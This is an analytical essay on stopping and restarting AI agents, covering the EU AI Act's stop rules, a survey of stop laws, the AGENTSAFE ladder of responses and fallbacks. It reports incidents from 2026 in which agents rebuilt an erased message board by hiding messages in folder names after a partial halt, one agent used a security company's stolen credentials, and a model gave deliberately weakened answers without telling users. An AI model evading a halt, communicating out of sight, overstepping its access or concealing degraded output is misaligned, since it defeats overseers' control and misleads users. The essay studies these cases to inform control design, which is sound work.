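Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". An agent that books gym classes would probably not count as high-risk. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

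Perez objects that rules of this kind rarely settle who may stop the system, when they may stop it, and what counts as a safe state. He surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again. Spacecraft engineers have written procedures for all three, and SOHO's controllers nearly lost their observatory by hurrying through the restart procedure.

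Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving economic and informational harms mostly lacked the legal authority. The 80 percent is probably too high as an estimate for all AI failures, because a system stopped in time often does no harm worth reporting. The division between technical and legal gaps is more useful, since it suggests that a law granting the power to stop agents would accomplish little without the technical means to stop them.

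A stop control can fail even when everyone present has the means and the authority to use it. Perez shows this with a case from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The hazard from an AI agent is usually much harder to see than this one was.

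### What remains after a halt

Suppose that the stop works perfectly and the model does nothing more. The incidents of 2026 show how much can be left over.

| What remains | Example from 2026 | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and completed actions | A false tip in police records, a canceled gym reservation | The recipient, once somebody explains what happened |
| Running code | Software that Claude published was installed on 15 real systems | The owners of those systems |
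| Stolen credentials | Claude used the credentials of a security company | The company, by replacing them |
| Other copies | OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board | Whoever controls all the copies and the storage they share |
| Dependent users | Customers lost two Anthropic models in June | The users, if they have an alternative |

The software in the second row was available for only about an hour, but stopping Claude at the end of that hour would not have removed the software from any machine. The people who could remove it worked for other organizations and didn't know it was there, so halting an agent in a case like this also requires a list of what the agent did and whom it affected. An outside system has to keep that list, because the agent can't supply it once stopped and might get it wrong while running.

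OpenAI accidentally tested a partial halt in early July, when the agents' heavy activity broke the service they were using to pass messages and the company rebuilt it. The rebuild erased the message board, but the agents soon made a new one by writing messages in folder names. Restarting with less stored information, as NASA's probes do, can clear out corrupted data, but the rebuild didn't remove the cause here, which was the agents' own ability and inclination to send messages.

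### The withdrawal of two models in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

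The government pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier to block the method. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

The documented effect on users was the loss of access. Americans lost it as well as the foreign nationals named in the order, and so did defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect other people's systems. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so customers could switch to an older one if their work allowed it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have rebuilt their operations around it. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government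 withdrew a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for years.

The case is better evidence about the controls. Anthropic could cut off all users or none, much as a plant with a single main valve has to shut down every unit to isolate one. The company would have needed a way to cut off only some users long before the order came, because nobody can build one in 90 minutes. The restart went better, coming in stages and after a specific repair. Perez says current rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about restarting this way.

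The withdrawal worked at all because both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If people had been able to download the weights, the company could have stopped offering the models but could not have stopped anyone from running them.

### Is "off" a safe state?

For the model itself, off is about as safe as a state can be. Unlike the Fukushima reactors, which still produced decay heat after shutdown, weights on a disk need no cooling, power or supervision, and they do nothing unless someone loads them into a computer. Off is therefore a passive safe state, provided that nobody else has a copy.

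The difficulty of switching off an AI agent lies in everything around the model, and it varies with the job. People can switch off an assistant that drafts letters at almost any moment and lose only a few paragraphs. An agent halfway through moving a company's records needs a tested fallback as well as a switch. Switching off an agent that sorts emergency calls is safe only if something else starts sorting them at once. The test from Fukushima applies here too: what has to keep working, for how long, and who will supply it.

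A made-up example shows how dependence on an agent can change the right response to the same alarm. Suppose the alarm is correct one time in 20, and a real fault would do 1,000 units of harm if the agent carried on. Ignoring the alarm then does 50 units of harm on average. A restricted mode, in which the agent can do less, prevents 80 percent of this harm and leaves 10 units. The disruption from each response depends on how many people rely on the agent.

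| | Carry on | Restricted mode | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people depend on the agent | 50 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 5 |
| Many people depend on it | 50 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 100 |

The operator should stop the agent in the first row, but in the second a full stop is worse than ignoring the alarm, even though the agent is just as likely to be faulty. Companies can move gradually from the first row to the second as more customers and departments rely on an agent, without anyone deciding to give up the option of stopping it. If the fault could do 100,000 units of harm, stopping would be right in both rows, so operators of very dangerous systems have the strongest reason not to let that dependence build up.

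### Restricted modes and their limits

Fable 5 had a restricted mode from the start. Classifiers sent requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, and users saw a notice when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable could also give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

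Keeping a restriction secret may make it harder to get around, but it removes much of the value of a fallback. A user who isn't told that an answer has been weakened won't know to try another tool or ask a person, and may build on the bad answer. A space probe, by contrast, has to report which of its fault protections are on.

The most detailed proposal for agents comes from Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*. They work at IBM and would replace the choice between running and stopping with a ladder of responses:

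1. Slow down or limit particular tools.
2. Pause the agent.
3. Cut it off from sensitive resources.
4. In critical cases, shut it down in a way that cannot be reversed.

An agent that behaves strangely could also drop into a read-only or search-only mode, while the system quarantines any tool or data connected with the incident. In one example, a hospital agent tries to open the records of patients not assigned to the doctor using it. It can then no longer make new queries or change data, but it can still summarize the charts it is allowed to see.

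Read-only access would have helped in some of the 2026 incidents. A read-only agent could not have sent the police tip or canceled the gym reservation. It might still have reached the data behind a fee, because that only required reading. Searching can also leak information, because the search engine's operator sees the agent's queries. Read-only access is therefore safe only in that it prevents the agent from changing things, just as inserting a reactor's control rods makes it safe only with respect to the chain reaction.

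Khan and colleagues also want operators to promise how fast a stop will work. Their example is a system that halts unauthorized access to a patient's records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9 percent of the time. A measurable target is better than a stop button with no guaranteed speed. But a computer can read a record in much less than 200 milliseconds, so the agent may have the data before the halt takes effect. For actions this fast, the system has to check permission before the agent acts, as Anthropic's classifier does. The target also allows up to one attempt in 1,000 to continue past 200 milliseconds.

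The proposal includes a plan to test these measures in 50 to 100 scenarios for each agent, but no results. Readers therefore can't tell from it how often the restricted mode would start when needed, or whether an agent in that mode would look for a way out. Investigators may want the agent's memory and running programs intact, so the system should save a copy somewhere the agent cannot reach before the irreversible shutdown at the top of the ladder destroys anything.

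### Services that can do without the agent

Perez wants the law to prepare for both failed and successful stops. He proposes a duty to keep a working stop wherever someone can halt an agent, emergency power to order interruptions by the companies that supply its computing infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. His plan also includes redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

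The simplest fallback is another model, which starts quickly and needs little practice but may have the same fault. Nearly all the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* relied on one of three model families, so two agents from different companies can stop working on the same day. A weaker model may also do the work badly, which is harder to notice than an outage.

People are a more independent backup, but much slower. Suppose an office uses an agent to process 1,000 applications a day, and its staff can handle 200 without it. During a 19-day interruption, as long as the one in June, the office would fall behind by 19 × 800 = 15,200 applications. If the agent could process 1,500 a day when it returned, it would need another month to catch up. The staff could prevent most of the serious harm by handling the 200 most urgent applications each day, but only if they can identify them without the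 agent.

Staff also have to remember how to do the work. If an office never runs without its agent, staff who could once process 200 applications a day on their own will probably manage only 50, and the office will discover this during an emergency. To find out sooner, it could switch the agent off for a day every few months and count how many applications its staff process.
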